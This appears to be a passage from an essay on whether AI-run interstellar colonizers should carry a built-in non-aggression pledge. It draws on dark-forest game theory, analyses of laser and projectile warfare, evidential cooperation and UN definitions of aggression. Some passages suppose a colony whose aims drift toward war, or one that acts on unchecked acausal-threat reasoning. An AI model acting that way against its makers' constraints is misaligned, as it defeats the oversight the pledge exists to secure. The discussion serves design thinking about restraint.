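*First Attack, Final Offensive* (Dam, 2026) examines how far such unseen parties weaken the case for striking. Ten of the sixteen treatments of the decision that Dam read assume that the players know everyone involved. In Dam's own model, a civilization tries to survive as long as possible. It can strike its neighbour, collaborate with it or do neither, and it is never sure that it has found everyone nearby.

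One of Dam's examples strongly favours striking first. The neighbour attacks in every period, and each attack succeeds 99% of the time. A strike against it succeeds 90% of the time, and other dangers leave a 90% chance of surviving each period. Over three periods, a civilization that strikes is present at the start of 2.63 of them on average, against 1.91 if it does nothing. Dam then allows for unseen parties that might attack the civilization, strike its neighbour or help it. Striking is sure to remain the better choice, whatever else the civilization believes about these parties, only if it thinks the chance that one of them acts is at most 44.5%. With two hundred later periods, the limit falls to 3.9%, though it stays at about 47% if none of them would help.

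This limit is below one half for every course of action. Above it, some beliefs about the unseen parties favour another choice, but others may not. Dam's theorem therefore rules out a general proof that striking is best. It also rules out a general proof that restraint is best if that proof considers only the known neighbour. Witnesses can even help an attacker. In another example, a strike reveals the civilization to a weak enemy, which attacks it first. A stronger enemy then turns elsewhere because its target may already be gone, and the civilization survives longer than if it had done nothing.

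### Critics and defenders

The economist Noah Smith, in *The Dark Forest hypothesis is absurd* (2024), objects to the idea that civilizations can hide, because space is mostly transparent. An advanced civilization could build large telescopes, inspect every star and destroy whatever it found, without waiting for a broadcast. He also distinguishes fearing a killer from becoming one. In earlier science fiction, aliens hid because a few others might be murderous, which he finds sensible. In the novel, murder is the rational choice for everyone. Ou's results support this distinction, because a few hostile civilizations are enough to justify hiding, while justifying a strike takes much more.

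The astrophysicist Moiya McTier raises other doubts in Andrews's *What if aliens exist—but they're just hiding from us?*, a National Geographic article last updated in October 2025. She thinks the hypothesis projects human fear onto aliens and doubts that every civilization would reach the same conclusion. Lane's *Self-Preservation and Information* responds to the first point by arguing that an advanced civilization would want to preserve itself and acquire resources whatever its final goals. This argument defends the novel's axioms, but Ou has shown that they are not enough.

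The planetary scientist Ian Crawford told Andrews that one civilization that exterminated all others would be enough to explain the silence. *Game Theory Narratives of the Three-Body Trilogy* (Navarro and Pereau, 2026) reaches a similar result with a volunteer's dilemma, in which every player wants a job done but would rather somebody else did it. If many civilizations discover the same planet, and destroying it is worth *v* to each but costs *c*, the chance that at least one attacks approaches 1 − *c*/*v* as their number grows. If the cost is a tenth of the value, the limit is 90%. However, the model assumes that the attack is anonymous and, contrary to the critics, that every civilization wants the planet destroyed.

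Karim Jebari, who co-wrote the earlier *A Game of Stars*, argues for restraint in *Saved by the Dark Forest* (Jebari and Asker, 2024). Jebari and Asker reason that if we found one civilization nearby, there would probably be many more that we had not seen. Since none of them has destroyed us, something must be holding them back, so we need not strike first. They leave open what that is. Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it looks, because our radio signals have been leaking for only about a century, and a strike in response could have come from at most 50 light years away. Korhonen estimates that even a million civilizations in the galaxy would be about 200 light years apart on average. Signs of life on Earth have been visible for much longer, so our survival does count against killers that target every living planet.

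By contrast, *Colder Wars*, an essay on the writer Gwern's website, claims that mutually assured destruction will not work in space and that pre-emptive strikes are almost guaranteed. This follows from the inequality only if strikes almost always succeed or attackers stay anonymous.

Ou also ran two simulations. In the first, a hundred civilizations copy the strategies of survivors. When 10% of them are hostile and strikes work 70% of the time, the share of the others that strike on sight falls to 2% or less in all twelve runs. Most victims had not yet found their attacker, so killing them removed little danger, while failed strikes and exposure did the attacker significant harm. In the second, civilizations grow at different rates, sometimes leap ahead, and decide using Ou's formulas. Those that are not hostile strike 68% of the neighbours they find that are at least five times smaller,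 but only 1% of their equals. They strike the weak because a weak neighbour may grow, contrary to Korhonen's expectation that the strong would leave the weak alone. However, when the loss from making a strike rises from 0.05% to 5% of the loss from extinction, the share of all discovered neighbours that non-hostile civilizations attack falls from 36% to 1%. The numbers depend on Ou's settings and are not evidence about real civilizations.

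### What a pledge gives up

A colony that keeps its pledge gives up whatever it would have gained by striking instead of waiting. In the worked example, it gives up nothing if a strike has a 95% chance of success, and at most 0.75% of everything it stands to lose if the chance is 99.5%. Even a strike that was certain to succeed and used no resources would gain at most *q* × *L*, plus any prize.

A colony therefore loses nothing by pledging if its neighbour is similarly strong and could hit back, if it cannot find all of the neighbour's settlements, or if witnesses are as dangerous as the neighbour. It does lose something in three situations. A strong colony loses the chance to destroy a weak neighbour easily and unseen before that neighbour outgrows it. A colony whose neighbour has already shown that it will attack may lose a good deal, as in Dam's example, unless the pledge's definition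 of an attack allows a response. And where the prize is large, the colony loses whatever it could have taken, even if the neighbour is harmless.

A pledge can also reduce *q*. Suppose a neighbour has a 20% chance of striking, 1 percentage point from hostility and 19 from fear, and a strike would destroy the colony 95% of the time. If the neighbour believes the pledge and stops being afraid, the colony's chance of destruction falls from 19% to about 1%, which is worth far more than the option of striking first in the worked example. If the neighbour does not believe the pledge, the colony gains nothing. If the pledge also forbids retaliation, believing it gives a hostile neighbour less to fear from attacking.

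## Comparing attack and defence across interstellar distances

In the worked example, striking first was worthwhile only if the strike had more than a 98% chance of success. Whether any weapon could be that reliable depends on how far it has to travel. In *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, Millidge (2025) analyses the case with the longest distance, a war between the Milky Way and the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light years away. Millidge assumes that each side uses the energy of its whole galaxy and has every useful technology that known physics allows, and that neither side is more than about ten times as strong as the other.

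Millidge concludes that interstellar war would be defence-dominant, meaning that holding something takes far fewer resources than capturing it. An attacker would use more resources than it could hope to gain over millions or even billions of years. Millidge is an AI researcher, not a physicist, and warns that he could easily be wrong about specifics. Some of his numbers are wrong, so they need checking.

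### Lasers

A civilization that surrounds its stars with solar collectors could turn much of their output into laser beams. Intergalactic space is so empty that a beam would lose almost no energy crossing it. Millidge estimates that a whole galaxy could focus about 10<sup>35</sup> watts on a spot a few hundred kilometres across. The victim would get no warning, because no sign of the attack could arrive before the beam. The equipment would not look threatening beforehand either, since the same lasers could send power between stars in peacetime.

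Millidge says such a beam would vaporize Earth in 10 microseconds. The energy that holds Earth together is about 10<sup>32</sup> joules, so a beam of 10<sup>35</sup> watts would take about a millisecond. Ten microseconds would require 10<sup>37</sup> watts, roughly the light output of the entire Milky Way.

He also says that mirrors thousands of kilometres across could focus the beam. Light spreads as it travels, and the mirror needed to focus it on a spot of width *s* has a width of roughly

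*A* ≈ λ*D* / *s*,

where λ is the wavelength and *D* the distance. For infrared light with a wavelength of 1 micrometre and a 300-kilometre spot in Andromeda, *A* is about 10<sup>11</sup> metres, or two thirds of the distance from Earth to the Sun. Millidge's own figure for telescopes, which obey the same formula, is close to this. He says that seeing a 1-kilometre object in Andromeda takes an array 100 times as wide as the Earth–Sun distance, which implies about a third of that distance for 300 kilometres.

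Neither error changes his conclusion. A swarm of collectors around a star is about as wide as the mirror needs to be. Even a 5,000-kilometre mirror would produce a spot about 5 million kilometres wide. At 10<sup>35</sup> watts, a planet like Earth inside that spot would absorb enough energy to break apart within a few minutes.

Lasers are limited by the age of the information used to aim them. When a beam from Andromeda lands, the picture used to aim it is 5 million years old. Stars and the black hole at the centre of a galaxy move predictably enough to hit anyway. But a free-floating habitat that changed its speed by 1 metre per second just after the light for that picture left it would be about a thousand Earth–Sun distances from where the attacker expected. The attacker can widen the beam to cover the whole area, but that weakens the beam, and the attacker has billions of other habitats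 to hit.

### Relativistic kill vehicles

A relativistic kill vehicle is a projectile that destroys by impact at a large fraction of the speed of light. One kilogram at 90% of light speed has the energy of about 28 megatons of TNT. Unlike a beam, the projectile can carry sensors and small engines, so it can choose a target on approach and follow it. Millidge thinks a galaxy could launch trillions of them or more, many of which would split into swarms of smaller warheads near the target.

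Because these projectiles travel more slowly than light, a defender can see them coming, as it could an expanding frontier. For a launch *D* light years away at a fraction *b* of light speed, the longest possible warning is

*D*(1/*b* − 1) years.

| Distance | At 50% of light speed | At 90% | At 99% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 light years | 10 years | 1.1 years | 37 days |
| 1,000 light years | 1,000 years | 110 years | 10 years |
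| 100,000 light years | 100,000 years | 11,000 years | 1,000 years |
| 2.5 million light years | 2.5 million years | 280,000 years | 25,000 years |

Millidge gives a warning time of 250,000 years for Andromeda if the projectile travels at 90% of light speed, and the 80,000 Hours host Rob Wiblin repeats the figure in a 2026 video about the analysis. The warning time is actually 280,000 years, because the projectile still has 250,000 light years to cover when the defender sees the launch.

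If the defender first notices a projectile partway through its flight, the formula still gives the warning time, with *D* as the projectile's distance at that point. A projectile first seen at Neptune's distance from the Sun arrives 28 minutes after its light if it travels at 90% of light speed, and two and a half minutes after at 99%.

The defender only has to make the projectile miss, not destroy it. Suppose a neighbour 10 light years away launches one at 90% of light speed towards a planet the size of Earth, and the defender fires a laser as soon as it sees the launch. The beam reaches the projectile about seven months before impact, when a sideways push of 0.35 metres per second is enough to make it miss. If the defender first sees it at Neptune's distance, the push has to be about 7 kilometres per second. Since the projectile can steer back, the defender must also blind its sensors or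 wreck its engines. Millidge thinks lasers could do both by burning off the outer surface, using a small fraction of the energy the attacker spent on the launch.

Defence depends on seeing the projectile. An attacker could keep it cold and dark, and radiate its heat away from the target. A defender could build telescopes on a galactic scale, station sensors far outside its own galaxy, and spread dust clouds that would damage fast objects and make them glow. Millidge thinks the defender has the advantage in this search, because almost nothing natural in intergalactic space is as large and fast as the projectile, but he does not consider this guaranteed.

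### Invasion ships

An invading force has to slow down when it arrives, which takes a lot of extra mass and is easy to see. In Armstrong and Sandberg's fusion design, nearly all of the 15-ton craft serves to slow down a 30-gram payload. If the same craft never braked, all 15 tons would arrive as a projectile. The braking rocket also points its exhaust at the defender, and Millidge expects a large fleet to burn for thousands of years where the defender can see it. Magnetic sails would not hide the fleet, since their drag produces heat that radiates in every direction.

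Any invaders that survived the landing would face an established industry whose supplies take at most centuries to arrive, while their own would take millions of years. Millidge therefore expects invaders to come late in a war, as small self-replicating probes that settle in ruined parts of the defender's galaxy and build weapons there.

The same disadvantages apply to an ordinary seed that lands near a hostile neighbour.

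### Preparing a defence

Millidge's defender avoids keeping anything important anywhere an attacker could predict, so attacking it would be "like trying to punch holes in a fog". It takes hydrogen out of its stars and distributes it among billions of habitats, each carrying fuel for billions of years and changing course at random every few thousand years. Anything still tied to a star or a black hole is expendable. The defender also keeps cold, hidden factories in reserve, many overlapping sensors and lasers, and enough weapons to strike back.

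Scattering a civilization for protection takes fuel, and the scattered habitats use energy less efficiently than collectors around stars. A scattered civilization also thinks more slowly, because parts of a large mind have to be close together to communicate quickly. It can't stay compact in peacetime and scatter when war begins, because a laser attack arrives without warning.

Millidge allows two exceptions to his claim that war is not worthwhile. First, an attacker may hate the other civilization so much, for ideological reasons for instance, that it ignores how many resources the war uses. It could then keep up a bombardment indefinitely. Second, a young or careless defender may still keep most of its industry around stars and planets, where an attacker could destroy it with few resources in one surprise strike.

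Wiblin adds that someone who objects to what another civilization does could probably stop it with fewer resources by negotiating or trading than by attacking. This works if the would-be attacker wants a particular change, but not if it wants the other side gone. Greed alone is not a reason to attack, because an AI that wanted only to make as many paperclips as possible would end up with fewer if it spent its resources on invading a defended galaxy.

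### Between neighbouring stars

The defender's advantage shrinks over shorter distances. Millidge says that between neighbouring star systems, or rival groups within one galaxy, attack and defence are "much more finely balanced", though he still thinks defence has a small advantage. Wiblin's summary leaves this out. The closer balance matters a great deal for a pledge because a colony's first neighbours are likely to be sister colonies.

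If a neighbour 10 light years away fired a laser powered by the full output of a star like the Sun, the information used to aim it would be 20 years old when the beam landed. A target habitat able to drift at 1 metre per second could by then be anywhere within about 630,000 kilometres of the expected spot. A beam wide enough to cover that whole area would still be about five times as intense as the light at the Sun's surface. At the same drift speed, a beam fired from Andromeda with the same power would have to cover a much larger area and would deliver only a few thousandths of a watt per square metre, which is harmless. To be about as safe from the nearby laser, the habitat would have to be able to drift at roughly a kilometre per second, which would reduce the beam to a fifth of the strength of sunlight on Earth.

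A mature colony with fusion engines could probably do that. A colony a few decades old could not, because it is still taking apart an asteroid or moon and collecting light from the star. Every colony therefore starts out within Millidge's exception for young defenders.

The two sides are also less likely to be equal. At the 54-year doubling time in Freitas's probe design, a colony that landed 200 years before its neighbour would be 13 times as large while both were still growing at that rate. That gap is too large for Millidge's comparison, which applies only within a factor of ten.

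*Colder Wars* argues that attack has the advantage across interstellar distances. It describes an attacker accelerating an asteroid or a small moon to a good fraction of light speed. If the defender blows it up, the fragments carry the same energy towards the same planet. If the defender tries to push it aside, lasers dug into the asteroid can fire back, and they only have to keep working until impact. The victim may not know who attacked, because the asteroid could have come from the victim's own outer system or from a third party's. *Colder Wars* accepts that a network of telescopes and a large laser would beat any plausible fleet of ships. It also accepts that the contest between an armed asteroid and a planet's defences could go either way, but then assumes that the attacker wins.

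Moons are much too heavy to use as interstellar projectiles. Neptune's moon Triton, which the essay mentions, has a mass of about 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> kilograms, and accelerating it to half the speed of light would take the Sun's entire energy output for about 25,000 years. Halley's Comet would take a little over two hours of that output, so a colony with a complete swarm of collectors around its star could launch a comet. At that speed, a defender 10 light years away would have ten years' warning if it saw the launch, and a sideways push of a few centimetres per second early on would make the comet miss, so the comet's lasers would have to protect it for years. The essay's case is therefore strongest for small, dark projectiles near the speed of light, and for attacks that start inside the victim's own system.

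Anders Sandberg, speaking to 80,000 Hours in 2023, also thought that the balance depends on scale. Earth orbit is dangerous because everything in it is close together and moving fast. Mars is safer because a missile takes months to get there and the target can move. As travel between stars improves, whole solar systems become easy to reach, so the danger could return. He thought the balance across a galaxy was unclear. He expected peace on the largest scale because cosmic expansion cuts regions off from one another. At that scale, even an unstoppable weapon, such as triggered vacuum decay, would be a disaster only for the region it could reach.

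### Around a single star

Rival seeds may head for the same star. The closest existing evidence about war across interstellar distances comes from military writing on satellites. *In Defense of Space Offense* (Kleitz, 2025) argues that attackers have the advantage in space near Earth because satellites have few of the nearby supplies, hiding places and fortified positions that help defenders on the ground. Kleitz recommends a "parallel offensive", in which a side defends itself by counterattacking at once. This raises the incentive to strike first, though Kleitz thinks deterrence and arms control can keep war from becoming inevitable.

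Inkstick's *With Starlink, Ukraine Is Making Space a Defensive Domain* comes to the opposite conclusion about constellations of thousands of satellites, because an attacker that destroys a few leaves the rest working. In *Space*, a US military journal article, Townsend (2018) points out that beliefs about the balance between attack and defence matter whether or not they are right. Armed forces that think attack has the advantage write doctrine and buy weapons to match, which reinforces the belief.

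Not all of Kleitz's reasons carry over to colonies. A colony has its factories and supplies at home, an advantage that satellites lack. But two colonies orbiting the same star would have very little time to react to an attack. At the distance between Earth and the Sun, a projectile travelling at 90% of light speed would arrive 55 seconds after the light from its launch. A laser would be aimed with information only 17 minutes old. In that time, a habitat accelerating at a thousandth of Earth's gravity would move about 5 kilometres, far less than the width of the beam. Large numbers of dispersed habitats would still help, as Inkstick's point about satellites suggests, but neither colony would have them soon after landing.

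### Claims that could last indefinitely

If star systems are easy to defend, whoever settles them first can keep them. Wiblin expects "a stable patchwork" of galaxies, each belonging to its first settlers, after a land grab lasting a few million years. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), by Forethought, a research group that studies the long-term effects of advanced AI, applies the same reasoning to single stars. Past periods of strong defence ended when someone invented a better way to attack, as happened with castles. But once a civilization has discovered everything, there would be no more such inventions, and the first division of the stars could last indefinitely.

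If defence is strong between stars, the rule for dividing them would matter enormously. Under "finders keepers", the groups with the most power when settlement begins would keep that power. An auction would favour whoever was richest at the time. Owners could still trade stars or give them away, but Forethought expects the final distribution to depend heavily on the first one. Millidge's analysis supports the premise of strong defence least at interstellar distances, and better between galaxies.

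A pledge never to attack would not stop a scramble for stars. The stronger defence is, the more a colony gains by arriving first, and it can claim every unoccupied star it can reach without attacking anyone. The pledge would then protect whatever distribution resulted, fair or not. *How to Make the Future Better* proposes limits on claims to resources beyond Earth, ranging from bans to a requirement for multilateral approval. Some could take effect only after a trigger, such as the space economy reaching 1% of the size of Earth's. Rules like these would have to be set before launch, because a pledged colony could not later take back by force what another had claimed.

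### Whether colonies still need a pledge

Attacks between mature, dispersed galaxies would not be worthwhile even without a pledge, so a pledge adds little. Its main use there is to guard against changes in the colony itself. Over millions of years, a colony's aims could drift until it wanted war whatever the losses, a kind of attacker for which Millidge makes an exception. If the pledge survived the drift, it would still forbid the attack.

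A colony that fears its neighbours has to scatter its industry and keep it moving, while one that trusts them can build around its star and think faster. A believed pledge between neighbouring stars could therefore also benefit the side that receives it, but a pledge from only one neighbour would help little. Scattering protects against every attacker in range, including strangers whose lasers give no warning, so a colony can safely stop only if it trusts all of them.

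Non-aggression pledges are needed most in the first centuries after landing, when colonies are small, fixed in place and often unequal. Millidge himself expects short wars early in a galaxy's history, wherever rival colonizers arrive at about the same time. A seed launched from Earth alongside its rivals would be in that situation, so its makers can't rely on distance to prevent war.

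## Weighing the reasons to spare civilizations that will never be met

A strong colony that finds a weak civilization, with no witnesses, has little to fear from destroying it. Some decision theorists think the colony may still have a reason to spare it, because of civilizations too far away for the colony to ever meet or hear from. Their argument relies on evidential cooperation, which means cooperating with agents one cannot affect because one's own choice is evidence about what similar agents choose. A colony that spares the weak civilization it has found gains evidence that strong civilizations elsewhere are sparing the weak ones near them.

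### The donation game

Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, explains the idea with a game adapted from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people each receive a letter and must answer C or D without talking to one another. Answering C gives each of the other nineteen players $2, while answering D gives the player $5. If everyone answers C, everyone gets $38, and if everyone answers D, everyone gets $5. But whatever the others do, each player gets $5 more by answering D than by answering C.

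Under causal decision theory, a player considers only the effects of her choice. Her letter cannot influence anyone else's, so she answers D. Under evidential decision theory, she considers what outcome to expect given each choice. If the twenty players are exact copies of one person in identical circumstances, they will all answer alike, so she can expect $38 if she answers C and $5 if she answers D. Near copies who differ in some childhood memory would still mostly give the same answer. Hofstadter called this kind of cooperation superrationality.

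On Earth the argument rarely matters, because people differ too much and usually have better evidence about each other than their own choices provide. Oesterheld applies it to a universe so large that many distant agents probably reason as we do. Some of them have different goals from ours, and sometimes each can help another's goals while giving up little of its own. In his example, someone who cares only about reducing suffering lives in a world with almost none left, and can add 1 unit to her own goal or 100 to the goals of distant strangers. If an art lover elsewhere, surrounded by art and suffering, faces the reverse choice and reasons the same way, both do better by helping each other's cause. Oesterheld explains in *Invitation to comment on a draft on multiverse-wide cooperation* that neither needs to check on the other. This reason for restraint therefore doesn't depend on rivals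 believing a pledge.

This argument depends on caring about places one can never reach. Makers who care about suffering or flourishing anywhere gain from the good behaviour of civilizations beyond their reach, but a seed built only to protect its own colony does not.

### Sparing a weak neighbour

Oesterheld describes a powerful civilization that meets a primitive one. The powerful civilization's advisors find the other's defences laughable and recommend destroying it and taking its resources. In a similar case, suppose a seed would gain 1 unit more by destroying its neighbour than by sparing it. Elsewhere, *N* civilizations that reason in similar ways face the same choice. The seed's makers care a little about the survival of civilizations anywhere, so each time one of the *N* spares its neighbour, that counts as a gain of *v* under the seed's goals. If the seed spares its own neighbour,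 the chance that each of the others does the same is higher by *r*.

A causal reasoner attacks, because sparing the neighbour costs 1 unit and changes nothing elsewhere. An evidential reasoner spares the neighbour if

*N* × *r* × *v* > 1.

The table shows the left-hand side when *v* is one thousandth of a unit. Restraint is worthwhile where the figure is above 1.

| Similar civilizations (*N*) | *r* = 50% | *r* = 1% | *r* = 0.001% |
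| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.00001 |
| 1 million | 500 | 10 | 0.01 |
| 1 billion | 500,000 | 10,000 | 10 |

No observation could settle which row applies, since most of these civilizations would lie beyond the part of the universe we can see.

Oesterheld expects correlations to be weak and relies on the large number of agents. Even if 99.99% of agents do not correlate with us at all, a billion others who each become 1% more likely to cooperate would mean 10 million more cooperators. He argues that many nearly independent small effects add up to an almost certain large one, so this is unlike betting on a tiny chance of a huge prize. That is right if we are uncertain only about what each civilization will do. But if we doubt that our choice is evidence about distant strangers at all, the billion small effects are either all real or all absent, and adding more of them does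 not make success more likely.

The table also leaves out civilizations that share the seed's goals. Makers who care about outcomes everywhere lose something whenever a like-minded civilization gives up a prize. In the case of a billion civilizations with *r* at 1%, suppose that one in 10,000 shares the seed's goals. The restraint of the others is worth about 10,000 units, while the restraint of the 100,000 like-minded ones loses about 1,000, so sparing the neighbour is still better. But if the like-minded civilizations are certain to do whatever the seed does, their restraint loses 100,000 units, and attacking is better. Once there are many civilizations of both kinds, the better choice no longer depends on their total number, only on how common each kind is and how strongly the seed's choice correlates with theirs.

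Having many agents who choose alike also strengthens the case for restraint only when one act benefits many distant parties at once. In one of Oesterheld's calculations, *n* agents all choose alike, and each can produce *b* for its own goals or *h* for each of *k* strangers picked at random. Helping is better when *k* × *h* > *b*, whatever the value of *n*, because each added helper is also another possible recipient. If sparing a civilization matters only to that civilization, a billion others doing the same does not strengthen the case. Restraint is more like a public good if distant observers care about it too. *Moral public goods are a big deal*, from Forethought, gives a similar example in which a million people each own a distant galaxy. All of them do better if everyone spends on something they all value instead of on simulations of themselves.

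### Agreeing on a compromise without talking

Agents who serve one another's goals must settle how much each agent's goals count. Oesterheld argues that they should all maximize the same weighted sum of their utility functions, which score how good each outcome is to each agent. The weights should be impartial, because agents who all favour their own goals miss some gains from trade. Choosing the weights is hard because the agents' scores have no natural common unit.

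Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, treats this as a bargaining problem. He agrees that agents must all maximize the same weighted sum of their scores to reach an outcome that nobody can improve on without making someone else worse off. But he argues against setting the weights by putting everyone's scores on a common scale, because that can leave some agents worse off than no compromise would. He suggests the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the agents' gains over what each would have had without a deal. Agents who cannot talk might all think of it independently, because it follows from a few plausible principles.

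In one of Treutlein's examples, two kinds of agent each divide their resources between their own goals and the other kind's, with diminishing returns. Cooperation adds the most value when each kind thinks the other is as common as itself, and none when each thinks everyone shares its own goals. Suppose each kind believes that a certain share of agents are of the other kind. If value grows with the square root of resources, the gains fall roughly with the square of that share, because an agent that thinks the other kind is rare both gives less and expects to receive less. By my arithmetic, cooperation then adds about 41% when the share is one half, 5% when it is one quarter and 0.6% when it is one tenth. If value grows with the logarithm of resources, the gains fall more slowly.

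Because of diminishing returns, a colony that already holds thousands of stars loses little by leaving one alone, unless its goals call for as much matter as possible.

### Norms that many civilizations might accept

In *Acausal normalcy*, Critch (2023) thinks that civilizations without causal contact would do better to work out shared norms than to strike bargains one by one. They could find these norms by reasoning about which rules most reflective beings would accept, much as moral philosophers do, without simulating each other in detail. He expects respect for boundaries to be one of these norms, meaning that one should enter someone's home, body or territory only with consent. On a cosmic scale, this norm would require aliens to somehow obtain our consent before visiting Earth.

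This norm would require more than a pledge not to attack, because a seed would break it just by landing uninvited in an inhabited system. Critch puts off the full argument for boundaries, and he strongly suspects that AI systems would not discover and obey such norms by themselves. Makers who want a seed to follow them would have to build them in.

Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, argues that powerful beings, which he calls the cosmic host, probably exist. They might be distant superintelligences, the operators of a simulation we live in, or gods. If they share norms, we may have prudential reasons to follow those norms, because what happens to us may depend on it. We may also have moral reasons, as a guest does to follow the rules of a house. He concludes that we should build AI to be a "good cosmic citizen" that is modest, lawful and cooperative, and that the host might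 not want a quarrelsome AI.

Bostrom's argument gives the makers of a colonizer a reason for restraint even if the colonizer never meets an equal. But the argument supports a general willingness to follow norms that nobody on Earth knows, which is much vaguer than a non-aggression pledge. *What can we say about the cosmic host* objects that the idea rests on poorly grounded assumptions about what advanced AI wants, whether aliens expand, and whether very different minds come to think alike.

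### Objections and replies

Causal decision theorists reject evidential cooperation because the seed's choice changes nothing far away. In a 2014 survey that Oesterheld cites, about 30% of philosophers gave the causal answer to Newcomb's problem, the standard test case, and about 20% gave the evidential one. Critics also describe cases in which evidential reasoning seems to lead to bad choices. Suppose a gene causes both a taste for chewing gum and throat abscesses, while the gum itself protects against abscesses. Refusing gum to avoid evidence of having the gene would be a mistake. Oesterheld replies that the gene creates a different kind of correlation from the one between agents who reason alike. Under several decision theories, a person would chew the gum and still cooperate with her copies.

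Even a causal reasoner should accept part of the conclusion if she acts early enough. Someone who learns that she will play the donation game tomorrow, against copies made of her tonight, should commit to cooperating today, because her commitment will cause every copy to cooperate. Makers of a self-copying seed are in the same position, since a pledge they install before launch shapes every later colony. Causal reasoning therefore supports peace among copies of one seed, but this argument gives no reason to spare aliens.

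Another objection is that our choices may correlate too weakly with those of minds unlike ours. In *Implications of evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023), Lukas Finnveden guesses that his choices are at least 10% as much evidence about people with different values as about people who share his, which would give him reason to care at least 10% as much about their values as about his own. He expects a weaker correlation with misaligned AIs, whose goals differ from what their makers intended, because their minds and circumstances are less like ours. In *Implications of ECL*, the version of the essay on his blog, he estimates that evidential cooperation makes it 1.5 to 10 times as valuable to influence how AI treats alien civilizations. That estimate relies on his intuition that we would care a little about aliens anyway.

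DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, is more sceptical. He thinks it plausible that agents correlate much more strongly with those who share their values than with those who do not, the condition that made attacking the better choice in the worked case. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* of work on evidential cooperation says that the topic is not currently one of the centre's research priorities.

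I think DiGiovanni's objection is the most serious one, because larger numbers do not resolve it. Finnveden's 10% and DiGiovanni's "much more" are both judgements about minds nobody has observed. Makers deciding on a pledge may be a somewhat better case than most, because the relevant correlation is with other makers facing a similar design choice. They therefore do not have to resemble whatever AI later faces the temptation.

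The argument may also protect only those who reason the same way. *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs* recommends helping, to a first approximation, agents who practise evidential cooperation. A young civilization that has never thought about it might not qualify. It also couldn't return the favour to a colony that spared it, though Oesterheld argues that this is no obstacle. In his donation ladder, each player can give $5 to the next player down or keep $2, and nobody can repay the player above. Players who don't know their place on the ladder still do better to give, because the player above them is probably reasoning in the same way. A young civilization might also come to practise evidential cooperation later, or share goals with distant civilizations that already do. A pledge that protected only civilizations that practise it would be a poor one, because the colony would have to judge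 how a civilization reasons before deciding whether to kill it.

### Acausal arguments for conflict

The same reasoning can support coercion. What each agent gets from a bargain depends on what would happen without one, so an agent can get a larger share by planning to do harm if there is no deal. Treutlein shows that a compromise built on such threats can be worse than no cooperation. He thinks coercion should not matter here, because nobody makes explicit threats to distant strangers. But he adds that it might matter for the same reason bargaining does, if agents form their expectations by imagining a negotiation. He also shows that a group can sometimes do better by leaving the general compromise and cooperating only with each other, and that two agents who cooperate can leave a third worse off than if nobody had. Strong colonies could therefore cooperate in ways that leave weak ones worse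 off.

It also matters who the distant agents are. In a comment on Critch's essay, Wei Dai suggested that most of them might be AIs that other civilizations created by accident. Another commenter expected the most aggressive expanders to hold most of the resources. A compromise with agents like these might favour expansion over boundaries. Critch also warned in the discussion that an agent might exaggerate its preferences to get more out of a shared sum. A ban on attacking leaves less room for this manipulation than a general promise to serve everyone's goals.

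Oesterheld thinks few agents would reason as we do and then choose the opposite, so sparing a neighbour is unlikely to be evidence that others will attack theirs. A large group also can't all be opposites of one another, because if A always does the opposite of B, and B the opposite of C, then A and C do the same thing.

### A fixed rule or the colony's own judgement

Knowledge can remove an evidential reason to cooperate. In another of Oesterheld's examples, a postal worker who predicts answers almost perfectly tells each player in the donation game that 18 of the other 19 will defect. A player's own choice then no longer gives her useful evidence about the others' choices, so she defects, as does nearly everyone else who hears such a prediction. Cooperation in the donation ladder breaks down in a similar way if the players learn their positions. The player at the top keeps the money because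 nobody is above her. The second player expects this and keeps hers, and so on down the ladder.

A seed's makers don't know whether it will be stronger or weaker than the neighbours it meets, but a colony knows once it finds a primitive one. The colony also learns more every century about who else is out there, so the evidential reason for restraint could disappear just when there is a weaker neighbour to spare. Bostrom makes the same point about norms, since some prudential reasons for following them may depend on uncertainty that a better-informed civilization no longer has.

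Oesterheld recommends updatelessness, which means acting as one would have committed to act before learning one's situation. The makers could try to build an AI that always reasons this way, or write the commitment into the seed as a pledge. The pledge seems safer because it does not require the colony to accept a disputed decision theory for thousands of years.

There are good arguments for leaving some decisions to the colony. Finnveden notes that future decision-makers will know far more about what other civilizations value, and warns that people who think they are racing to bind themselves first could make unwise commitments. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to be better than us at working out what any cosmic norms require. These arguments apply mainly to positive cooperation, such as how much to help strangers and whose goals to serve. The makers can leave those questions open and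 still forbid attacks. Finnveden's *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations* suggests complementing a fixed rule by shaping an AI's values to avoid spite and unwillingness to compromise.

I would fix the ban before launch and not let the colony make exceptions based on what it thinks distant civilizations want. Otherwise, a colony that worked out a clever argument for acausal threats could act on it, and nobody would be close enough to check its reasoning. The rule would also forbid a pre-emptive attack that most distant civilizations would welcome, such as one against a neighbour preparing to destroy every civilization it finds.

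## Defining what counts as an attack

Makers who build a ban on attacks into a colonizer before launch must also define "attack", because the colony will have to apply the ban in situations nobody foresaw. The definition can depend on how much damage an act does, whether it crosses somebody's boundary, or whether those affected agreed to it. Lawyers who faced the same problem between states instead listed the acts that count.

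### A list of forbidden acts

The UN General Assembly's *Definition of Aggression* (1974) first defines aggression as the use of armed force by one state against the sovereignty, territorial integrity or political independence of another. It then lists seven kinds of act, including invasion, bombardment and the blockade of ports. Two others on the list fit seeds surprisingly well: keeping forces in a country after the agreement that let them in has ended, and sending armed bands or mercenaries to fight. A colony could stay somewhere after its permission had ended, or build machines that are not copies of itself and send them to attack.

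Agreeing on this text took more than twenty years. The international lawyer Elizabeth Wilmshurst recounts in *Definition of Aggression*, a 2008 note for the UN, that three special committees failed before a fourth succeeded. An expert studying the question for the UN in 1951 thought that aggression "by its very essence, is not susceptible of definition". Others feared that any list of acts would be incomplete and therefore misleading. Earlier drafts covered organising and supporting armed bands as well as sending them, but negotiators narrowed that passage to reach agreement. A pledge should keep the wider wording, or a colony could arm one neighbour against another without breaking it.

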